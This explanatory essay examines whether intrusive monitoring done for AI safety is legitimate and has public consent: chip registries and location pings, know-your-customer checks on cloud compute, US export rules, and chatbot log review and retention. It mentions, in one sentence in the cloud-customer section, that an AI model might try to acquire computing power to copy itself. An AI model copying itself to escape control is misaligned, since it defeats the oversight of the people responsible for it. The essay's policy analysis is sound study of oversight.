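# Legitimacy and public consent for intrusive monitoring done in the name of AI safety

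## Legitimacy, consent and the three kinds of monitoring

Governments and AI companies monitor who builds AI systems, who uses them and for what, and safety is one of the reasons they give. They want to keep advanced chips from military rivals, to catch people who seek help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and to keep children off services meant for adults. The monitoring takes three main forms: officials collect information on AI chips and data centres, companies store and review what people type to chatbots, and companies check who their customers are, sometimes because the law requires it. All of this raises the old philosophical question of what could give anyone the right to watch others, and the practical question of whether people will continue to tolerate it.

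### Who watches whom

Compute is the processing power that AI models need for training and use, together with the chips that supply it. Compute monitoring means collecting information on where those chips are, who uses them and for what. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this appeals to regulators. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and only a few companies can make the chips. The options the paper discusses include compulsory reports of large training runs, an international chip registry, and checks on a data centre's workload that keep the details private. The United States has started with customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced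 chips (BIS, 2026). According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Compute monitoring covers chipmakers, resellers, cloud companies and large AI developers. The government gets mostly metadata, such as a chip's location, a customer's name or an amount of use. Ordinary people hardly appear in it, provided the rules exempt small machines, as Sastry and colleagues recommend.

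Conversation logging reaches hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything. A commercial chatbot usually runs on its provider's servers, so the company receives every prompt. It can store prompts and outputs, use software to flag worrying ones, and have staff read some of those. It may then close an account or go to the police. A private firm does this monitoring, but courts and investigators can order it to hand over what it keeps. The firm sees both the content of conversations and metadata such as the time and the account.

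An identity check requires users or customers to prove who they are, or how old they are, before they get access. A member of the public may have to show a passport or scan their face, while a business may have to provide registration papers under know-your-customer rules, which governments first imposed on banks. The check attaches a name to the account, so a stored conversation becomes a record of an identifiable person, although the check itself does not expose what that person later types. It also burdens many people it is not aimed at, because a service that wants to identify the children among its users has to check the adults too.

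### The right to monitor, and the willingness to put up with it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the German sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its subjects have faith in it, whether because the order is old, because its leaders inspire them or because they trust its legality. Such faith produces steadier obedience than self-interest or habit. Weber's theory is about public acceptance, meaning whether people in fact support or tolerate a measure, which surveys, votes and behaviour show. Normative legitimacy concerns whether an authority has the moral right to impose the measure, whatever people think of it.

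The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that no such right can come from belief alone. If it could, he points out, a government could raise its own legitimacy by indoctrinating its citizens. People have often come to feel obliged to rulers whose only hold over them was force. Belief can also be mistaken in the other direction, as when a deceived or war-weary public withholds support from a state that is entitled to it.

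A chatbot company can illustrate both. Suppose it promises that staff read only the conversations that software flags for weapons-making, and its users accept this, but staff actually read whatever they like. Acceptance is high, but it gives the company no right to monitor users because it rests on a lie. Now suppose the company keeps its promise, under a law that an elected parliament debated openly and a court supervises, but users come to believe that staff read everything because of a forged memo. Acceptance collapses, but this doesn't change any right the company had to run the narrow review.

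Simmons also distinguishes justifying a kind of institution, which means showing that it is worth having, from showing that a particular body may run it. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, the right to rule depends on the actual history between ruler and subject, so even a good state would lack that right if someone had imposed it by force on people who never agreed. Evidence that log review prevents attacks would therefore count in favour of having log review, but it would not show why a particular company or ministry should be the reviewer. Legitimacy can also hold toward some people and not others, which is awkward for a service whose users mostly never voted for the legislature that regulates it.

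Many philosophers find this too demanding. Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out his view). A competent safety agency might gain authority over AI developers this way without anyone's consent. But it would have to actually be competent, and outsiders can seldom check the work of a body that monitors in secret.

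*The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham, 1991) offers social scientists a standard that falls between Weber's and the philosophers'. Power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that those rules fit beliefs shared by the powerful and the subordinate, and that the subordinate have shown consent through some recognised act, such as voting or entering a contract. Beetham thinks it is a mistake to measure legitimacy by asking people whether they believe a regime is legitimate, because the evidence is public and lies in the law and in the match between rules and beliefs. In his example, British voters still believed that parliament should represent the votes cast, but election results drifted away from the votes, and the electoral system's legitimacy weakened well before the public objected. A monitoring programme's legitimacy could likewise be weak for years, even while the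 programme is lawful and popular in the polls, because it does things that most people assume it does not do.

### What counts as consent

Consent in the full sense is informed, voluntary and revocable. Consent is express when people say yes or sign an agreement, tacit when others infer it from their conduct, and hypothetical when the claim is only that they would agree if asked under suitable conditions.

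Locke (1690), in *Second Treatise of Government*, held that only consent could subject a free person to a government, but he knew that few people ever give it expressly. He therefore argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or simply travelling freely on the highway. The resulting obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment does, and only an express promise can make the traveller a permanent member of the society.

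Hume argues in *Of the Original Contract* that staying in a country is little evidence of consent to its government unless people think they have a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot simply leave. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when the only way off is to jump into the ocean and drown. The one fairly good case of tacit consent Hume allowed was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

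Few users know what they are agreeing to when they click "agree" on a chatbot's terms of service. When the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join an invented social network, about three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses that allowed the site to share data with the US National Security Agency and demanded a first-born child as payment. Although clicking "agree" resembles express consent, it is closer to Locke's tacit consent, which a traveller gives to a country's laws by using its highway. Even by Locke's lenient standard, the traveller's obligation ends on leaving the road, whereas a company's logs can outlast a user's account. Tacit consent therefore does not seem to justify keeping conversations after the user has left.

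Hume's objection applies to some users much more than to others. A person who can switch to a rival that stores nothing, or run a model on a home computer, has a real way to refuse monitoring. Refusing is harder for an employee whose firm has moved its work onto one chatbot, and it would be harder for everybody if all providers kept logs on the same terms or the law made identity checks universal.

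Beetham and Simmons would probably disagree about whether the click commits the user to anything. For Beetham, a conventional act of consent creates a commitment even when people perform it out of self-interest, though probably few users see the click as such an act rather than as a step toward using the service. Simmons holds that consent given in ignorance does not bind. On either view, the click covers only the person who makes it, not the friend or patient that person describes in a prompt.

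Arguments from safety tend to rely on hypothetical consent, claiming that any sensible person would accept some monitoring to avoid a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for global surveillance starts from the largest kind of disaster. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) describes the social-contract tradition as using rational agreement as an approach to justification, with some of its theories relying on hypothetical instead of actual consent. Simmons would accept such an argument as a justification for an arrangement, but as little more than that. People have a reason to consent to an arrangement if it is a good bargain, but no one may assume from this that they have consented.

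### Support for policies and support for institutions

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is satisfaction with what an institution does, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the institution itself. Someone may dislike an age check but comply because parliament voted for it, while someone else may like the idea of tracking chips but distrust the ministry that would do the tracking.

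Diffuse support matters most when a decision goes against people. In *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy*, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski cite the hypothesis that people who think particular court rulings are wrong will still accept them if they respect the court as generally "impartial, just, and competent". But later research on the US Supreme Court found that repeated dissatisfaction with rulings can weaken loyalty to the court itself. An AI company probably starts with less diffuse support than a court does. Its users may like the product, but that is specific support, which can disappear as soon as the product annoys them.

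Tyler had earlier looked for the source of such loyalty in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), for which he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and about half of them again a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether officials had heard their side, seemed neutral and treated them with respect than on whether they won or lost. The study relied on people's own reports of their compliance, mostly with everyday laws such as those on speeding and littering, so applying its findings to surveillance is a large extrapolation. Users also usually never find out that a reviewer has opened their conversation, so unlike a driver stopped by the police, they have no procedure to judge until an account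 disappears or a newspaper prints the story.

Fairness therefore has to come from how the rule is made, and from notice and appeal afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster, the American chip rule went on public display on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, which left the affected companies little time to respond before it bound them. Asking people first may not help much either if their answers don't affect the decision. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities near planned data centres that often report being consulted by companies but rarely feel heard. Their complaints concern water and electricity bills, but a sham consultation on monitoring would invite the same reaction. A convincing sham would raise Simmons's worry about Weber, that an authority can stage fairness and people who feel well treated may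 still be dealing with somebody who has no right over them.

### Information norms and proportionality

People who willingly share information in one setting may object strongly when it turns up in another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this by treating privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A full description of a flow includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the condition on which it passes, such as confidence or a court order. Changing any of these may break the norms. For example, a doctor can properly send a patient's test result to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

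Someone who tells a chatbot about a drinking problem presumably expects the model to use the fact in its answer. If a safety reviewer, a police officer or an advertiser could also see it, that person might accept one of them and not the others. This is why function creep, the use of monitoring data for purposes other than the one first announced, can offend people who did not object to the original collection. Chatbots are a hard case because the norms are still unsettled, and people use the same service as a search box and as a confidant, sometimes within the hour. Tran and colleagues have tested some of these norms in an experiment on chatbot privacy. Nissenbaum holds that a new flow of information that departs from existing norms may be defensible if it serves the purposes of the setting, and the interests of the people in it, better than the old one did.

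Courts in many countries weigh intrusions of this sort with a proportionality test. The wording varies, but the steps are much the same, and a measure must pass all of them. The authority must name a legitimate aim, show that the measure is suited to it, and show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. The court then asks whether the harm to people's rights is excessive for the benefit gained.

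Suppose a rule required every chatbot user to show a passport, so that nobody could get anonymous help with a biological weapon. Its aim would plainly be legitimate. Its suitability would be doubtful if an attacker could borrow an account or download a model instead. Necessity would be harder to show, because checking only users who want detailed help with dangerous pathogens might protect the public almost as well and leave everyone else alone. If the rule passed these tests, the court would have to weigh the lives it might save against the exposure of hundreds of millions of people, using probabilities that nobody knows well.

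Judging whether monitoring is necessary requires comparing how intrusive the alternatives are, but the available comparisons tend to measure other things. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of three researchers who had compared ways of locating exported chips. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach trusted servers and return, met all four criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. These results are useful for judging suitability and price, but none of the four criteria measures how much a method reveals about a lawful owner. Officials may end up weighing intrusiveness themselves, because the proposed Chip Security Act would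 let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, according to Rehman's (2026) analysis of the version a House committee passed in March 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

### Three tests of durable legitimacy

Monitoring has durable legitimacy if it is both justified and still accepted by the public after people learn its drawbacks, after a scandal and after a change of government. Lasting acceptance alone is not enough. Hume remarked that over time a nation comes to treat a family it first regarded as usurpers as its lawful princes, and people can presumably get used to unjustified surveillance in the same way.

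The test of known costs is included because people readily support monitoring before they learn its drawbacks. A survey question about tracking chips to stop smugglers mentions a benefit but no drawbacks. These may include public spending, accounts closed after false alarms, leaked passport scans, and people without papers losing access to the service. Support counts for more when it comes from people who have heard about such drawbacks, and for even more when they have experienced them.

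A scandal tests the institution as well as the monitoring measure. Support will nearly always dip when a leak or an abuse by staff comes to light, so the dip itself is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is whether support recovers and whether an inspector or a leaker found the abuse. Beetham's electoral example suggests also checking whether the scandal changed people's beliefs about what monitoring should be, or only showed them that the practice had long since departed from those beliefs.

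Monitoring powers and databases can outlast the government that set them up. Someone who accepted identity checks because they trusted the ministers in office may feel quite differently about the checks under their successors. Acceptance therefore matters most when it comes from people whose own side is out of office. A similar problem arises when a company changes hands and the new owner takes over its logs.

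## Monitoring of chips and data centres

Government monitoring of AI chips ranges from counting how many a company has, which reveals nothing about the models they run, to sending people to read the code. The steps in between are location checks, checks on cloud customers, reports of large training runs, and software that estimates what kind of work a data centre is doing. With each step, the authorities learn more about danger but also see more of what companies and their customers would like to keep private. Most American measures so far are close to the counting end of this range.

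### Registers and location checks

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved address, so a regulator can look up where a chip should be but can't confirm that it is there. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows the true figure because investigators know only about the schemes they uncover. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

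Location checks test whether chips are where the register lists them. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose comparison Tavenner described, rejected satellite positioning, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video as not secure enough. Their preferred electronic method was the ping. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply.

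Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables bend and routers add delay. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometres to the radius, so a useful system needs servers near the data centre, or several servers whose circles overlap.

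An owner can slow the reply and make a chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server. It would fail a 10-millisecond test unless the smuggler had extracted its secret key and put the key in a machine in Singapore. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for the best achievable accuracy, which corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond. Even that is too coarse to tell central Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

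A chip's reply to a ping contains nothing about its work, so a chip used to design a pathogen would send the same reply as one used to forecast rain. Over several months, the pings show when a chip was running or moved, and pings from a whole fleet show how much capacity a company has at each site. Competitors would like to know that, but it doesn't expose anyone's prompts or training data.

Chipmakers can impose such checks by contract. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delays with server telemetry. Telemetry,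 the readings a machine sends about its own state, could reveal much more than a ping, depending on which readings leave the data centre. The US government might also see the data. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the software as able to track processors for US government audits.

The proposed Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. The House committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. "Periodic" audits at the approved site would count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence first, and wants random or very short-notice visits. Such visits would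 probably catch more violations, but they would also burden honest owners more.

By early December the act was close to joining the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a set of chip bills. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of them, and that the text could appear within days. None of this was law yet, and although a vote for the whole package would make it law legitimately, that vote would be weak evidence that legislators, let alone voters, had agreed to chip tracking in particular. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described a growing consensus in Congress after a spy scandal,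 and such support may fade once the scandal leaves the news.

### Checks on cloud customers

Somebody who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore proposed adapting banks' customer checks. A cloud company would verify the identity of anyone who wanted a very large amount of compute, keep records, and report customers who matched government-specified "high-risk" profiles. The government could then order the company to refuse some of those customers. Authorities have finer control over rented chips than over exported ones, because a cloud company can switch off a customer's access, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

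The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which a cloud company can work out from its billing records without opening the customer's files. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

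Egan and Heim say that their approach needs no privacy trade-off, since providers already know how much compute each customer uses. They are right that it collects no new data, but sending billing records to a security agency gives the data a new recipient and a new purpose. On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, that change needs its own defence. Egan and Heim also mention that checking whether a customer is a real legal entity could stop an AI model from acquiring computing power to copy itself.

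In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with malicious cyber activity (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The companies would have given the government each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses and source of payment. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and partly on an order from the end of Trump's first term about checking foreign cloud customers.

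Trump's administration issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, twenty-two months after the revocation. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that serves companies from China or other embargoed countries on a large scale. A company counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

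To know whether it needs a licence, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, where the parent company has its headquarters, and how much compute the customer uses across all linked sites. A firm with an office and staff in Singapore may have a Chinese parent. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a legal note on earlier guidance, had already advised exporters to trace beneficial ownership wherever their customers operate. The data centre also has to watch for changes, because the rule applies when a lawful use later becomes restricted. The threshold does not depend on what the customer computes.

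### Reports, workload classification and inspection

To report a large training run, the developer or its cloud company tells a regulator how much compute the run used and when, perhaps with a description of the model. The amount of compute is a rough guide to capability and a worse one to danger. Lu notes that some models with harmful uses need little compute, and that a developer can split a large project into pieces that each fall below the reporting threshold. Such evasion gives regulators a reason to ask for more, including for cloud companies to share information about their customers with each other, as Egan and Heim suggest.

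Workload classification would help with some of this. Software can measure how many chips are working together, how much data they exchange, how much power they draw and for how long, and infer whether they are training a model or serving one to users. The cloud company sees the measurements, and the regulator might get only the label. A large physics simulation could be mislabelled as training, which could put an innocent customer under suspicion. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the model is for protein research or malware. The 2024 proposal would have covered models based on their capabilities, but it left the Commerce Secretary to decide how to determine those capabilities.

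Judging what a model is for generally requires examining its code, its training data or the model itself. An inspector would see trade secrets worth billions of dollars, and a careless or corrupt one could let the model leak. Training sets in fields such as health and finance also often contain information about identifiable people, so inspection extends the effects of compute monitoring to members of the public who don't rent chips.

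### Export control and AI safety

BIS justified the November rule on national security grounds, saying it would stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip exports. It did not present the rule as protection against accidents or models that escape control. Egan and Heim wanted one scheme to serve both purposes, understandably, since the same customer record can be used for either.

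Export control and AI safety nevertheless require monitoring different things. An export controller wants to know where a chip is and which country its user answers to. A safety regulator would want to know about the world's largest training run even if an American company ran it in Texas, and would have little interest in a Chinese retailer's recommendation system. Evidence that pings catch smugglers is therefore evidence that they make AI safer only if we assume that the most dangerous models are those of America's rivals.

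Mixing the aims may also make safety monitoring harder to agree on. A Chinese company that sees location data used to deny it chips has good reason to refuse a safety check that relies on the same hardware. In 2025, the new US administration revoked the order that contained the broader case for AI oversight, but the monitoring of foreign cloud customers returned as export control, so anyone who had accepted it as a safety measure would have seen it justified on different grounds.

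### Usage records, encrypted content and the US Constitution

Lu's legal argument starts from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the state. It applies to a private company's search only if the company is acting as the government's agent. Courts have considered when that happens in cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online platforms to report any such images they find but does not force them to look, so several appeals courts have held that a platform that chooses to scan for them is not a government agent.

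Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would have been fairly safe from legal challenge, because it required cloud companies to report what they knew and did not tell them to search. A duty to examine training data would be harder to defend. The big cloud companies could hardly claim to be doing it for their own business reasons, since there is no public sign that they currently look inside their customers' models. Automated flags raise a further difficulty, because courts disagree on whether the police may open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed.

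Even when the state is behind the search, the customer is protected only if they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Someone who encrypts data clearly expects privacy, and Lu compares encryption to a locked container to argue that this expectation is reasonable. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued instead that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from reading what they lawfully hold. Lu replies that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good key, and that the Supreme Court has since been willing to treat large stores of digital data as a special case.

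Usage records have much weaker protection. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. By analogy, the state could probably obtain records of how much compute a customer bought and when, while the encrypted content would stay protected.

A cloud company might argue that its customers agreed to searches when they accepted the terms of service, but courts are split on this. One federal court found that a user of Microsoft's storage service had consented to a scan because the terms let the company look at private folders to enforce its rules. An appeals court held that an email provider's right of access did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. A third court held that using a service can amount to consent if the terms make clear that the company will actively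 help the police. The terms of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds say that customers control their own data, and none say that the company will monitor content for law enforcement. Lu thinks such wording may well be too weak to waive any rights. The third court's position is close to the ordinary idea of informed consent, though it too assumes that customers read the terms.

The First Amendment protects cloud companies themselves by limiting the government's power to make them speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A customer's name or the length of a training run would qualify. A company's opinion on whether a model could help an attacker might not, and a court would then examine the requirement more strictly.

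Lu's most far-reaching argument concerns forced decryption. If a company has built a service so that it cannot read its customers' data, a law requiring access would force it to write new software, which was the issue in Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. Some courts have held that encryption code is a form of expression. Lu argues that a compulsory backdoor would make companies contradict their own public promises, and that it would expose every customer in order to monitor a few, while determined attackers would add their own encryption. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, because many courts distinguish expressive code from code that makes a machine work, and the best-known ruling that code is speech was later withdrawn. Apple's case ended without a decision because the FBI got into the phone by other means.

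The 2024 proposal was about foreign customers, who may have the least constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search abroad of property belonging to a foreigner without substantial ties to the United States. The American constitution may therefore be a fair guide to what monitoring Americans will tolerate in their own cloud, but the people whom American monitoring mostly targets cannot rely on it in the same way.

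### Confidential computing

Data normally has to be decrypted before a processor can work on it. Confidential computing processes it inside an isolated part of the hardware that even the cloud company's staff cannot read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it, and Google promotes it specifically for AI. When a customer uses it, the cloud company finds it nearly impossible to inspect the content, which is much of the reason Lu expects compulsory access to require a backdoor.

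The same hardware could help a regulator, because it can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that a particular program is running, without disclosing the data. If that program counted the operations in a training run, a company could prove that the run had stayed under a limit. Lu likewise hopes for technology that lets regulators learn only whether a customer is complying.

The drawback is weaker verification. An attestation identifies a program by a kind of digital fingerprint, which is useful if the regulator already knows and trusts that program but doesn't reveal what a new one is for. It covers only machines that take part, so a developer could run the dangerous work elsewhere. It also depends on the honesty and competence of the chip's designer. And the party under scrutiny often owns the machine, which gives it the time and physical access to attack the hardware. An inspector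 who could read everything would have fewer of these blind spots. Lu accepts that regulators face a trade-off, since monitoring becomes less useful as they receive less information.

### Objections from chipmakers, China and countries with little compute

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision about neoclouds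 two weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. "Untested" is a better objection, since software that works for cooperative customers may fail against smugglers, and CSET's researchers themselves say that pings have serious limitations.

Chipmakers also worry that monitored customers will buy elsewhere. Egan and Heim similarly expect that a total ban on Chinese access to American clouds would cost American companies business and push China to build up its own supply. They propose targeted checks instead, but these work only if foreign customers believe the checks will remain targeted.

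On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A year later Beijing attacked a US plan to put chip controls in a defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

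Supporters of location checks can correctly reply that a ping needs neither access to data nor the power to switch a chip off. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else, and an update could add functions later. Letting buyers examine the code and refuse updates would address much of this objection. It would also make the checks easier to evade, because smugglers could study the system and keep old weaknesses open by refusing updates.

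Countries with few chips of their own object mainly to having no say. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips leak from there to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have sorted every country into tiers, but after protests from industry and partner countries, the American government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

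Supporters reply that chips really are diverted through third countries, and that customer checks let honest buyers use chips that a cruder policy would deny them. This supports checking everyone in a country where chips go missing. It gives less support to exempting companies by nationality, unless American companies are much less likely to let chips be diverted. Egan and Heim also list US leverage over other countries' AI standards as a benefit of compute oversight, and a government without a chip industry could object to oversight for that very reason.

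### Consent by firms and foreign states

Companies have no private life, and states inspect banks and nuclear plants without their consent. If a data centre can endanger outsiders, its owner's refusal should not be enough to prevent monitoring. Within a country, the public's consent then matters most, given through a legislature that has openly debated the rule. Companies are still owed notice, a hearing and protection for their secrets. Their customers and the people in their datasets also have interests, which the company might not defend.

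Exporters sometimes describe monitoring as a condition of sale that the buyer is free to decline, but that freedom depends on whether anyone else sells comparable chips. A neocloud that has built its business on Nvidia's chips may not feel much freer than Hume's passenger at sea. The November rule is harder to describe as a condition of sale because it applies to chips that buyers already own, and they can hardly have agreed to it when they bought them. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

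Foreign states usually consent to inspection by treaty, in exchange for the right to inspect the other side. American chip rules give them no such right. A treaty would be a better basis for consent, although a government's signature is weak evidence that its people consent if they cannot vote the government out.

In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing would presumably require each country to check how fast the others were developing AI, which a location ping cannot measure. Countries would have to rely mainly on workload classification and reports of training runs, with confidential computing to make these checks acceptable to rivals.

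Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would add compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside AI laboratories and a government power to block risky training. This goes well beyond any of the chip rules because the evaluators would see the work itself. It also aims at safety directly and falls on the leading American companies, including Amodei's own. He and the letter's signatories have given express, informed consent to monitoring they would work under, which is rare in this field. They cannot consent for competitors, though, such as a smaller laboratory that had to admit the same evaluators. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

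## Logging and review of conversations with AI

Unlike chip rules, which mostly don't involve content, conversation logs record what people tell chatbots, including details about their health, marriages and employers. Companies say they review only a small part of these logs, mainly to find users who are breaking the rules or planning to hurt somebody. Whether users could reasonably agree to this depends partly on how often companies flag the wrong people and on who else can access the stored text.

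### From a prompt to a police referral

Once the provider has stored a prompt and its answer, software called a classifier scores the text for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier for violence might give each conversation a score between 0 and 1 and flag everything above 0.9. The company chooses that cut-off, and lowering it catches more dangerous users but also flags more harmless ones. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the law professor Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and interfaces of five chatbots. He notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has software summarise conversations to detect patterns of abuse across a whole account.

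A flagged conversation can go to a human reviewer. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described this process for ChatGPT users who seem to be planning to harm others. A small team trained on the company's rules reads the conversations and can ban the users. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may refer the case to the police. At that time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm because it considered conversations with ChatGPT "uniquely private".

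Many flags lead to no action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company can dismiss a flag as low-risk or harmless. If it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal, but users usually don't hear about flags that lead to no action. Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when the company escalates their conversation, or giving them a log of who has had access. Immediate notice would warn a real attacker, but delaying it by a few months would avoid most of that problem.

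All five providers reserve the right to have people read chats, and the purposes include customer support and improving the model as well as safety. Outside contractors may do some of the reading. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them, because other companies' workers review millions of conversations without users' consent.

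### Retention periods and what users know

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen immediately and from the company's servers later, if at all. Christakis found the limits below in the providers' published documents as of 23 February 2026.

| Service | Ordinary storage | Reviewed or flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Temporary chats: about 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period clearly disclosed |
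| Gemini | Up to 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| Claude | Deleted chats: up to 30 days. Back-end copies: 30 days, or up to 5 years if the user allows training | Flagged chats: up to 2 years. Classifier scores: up to 7 years |
| Grok | Deleted and private chats: about 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period disclosed |

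DeepSeek, the fifth service, doesn't clearly specify how long it keeps reviewed chats either. A classifier score kept for seven years records that someone's conversation once looked dangerous, years after the conversation is gone. "Temporary" and "private" modes keep a chat out of the user's history and out of training, but the company still holds it for a while and can check it for abuse.

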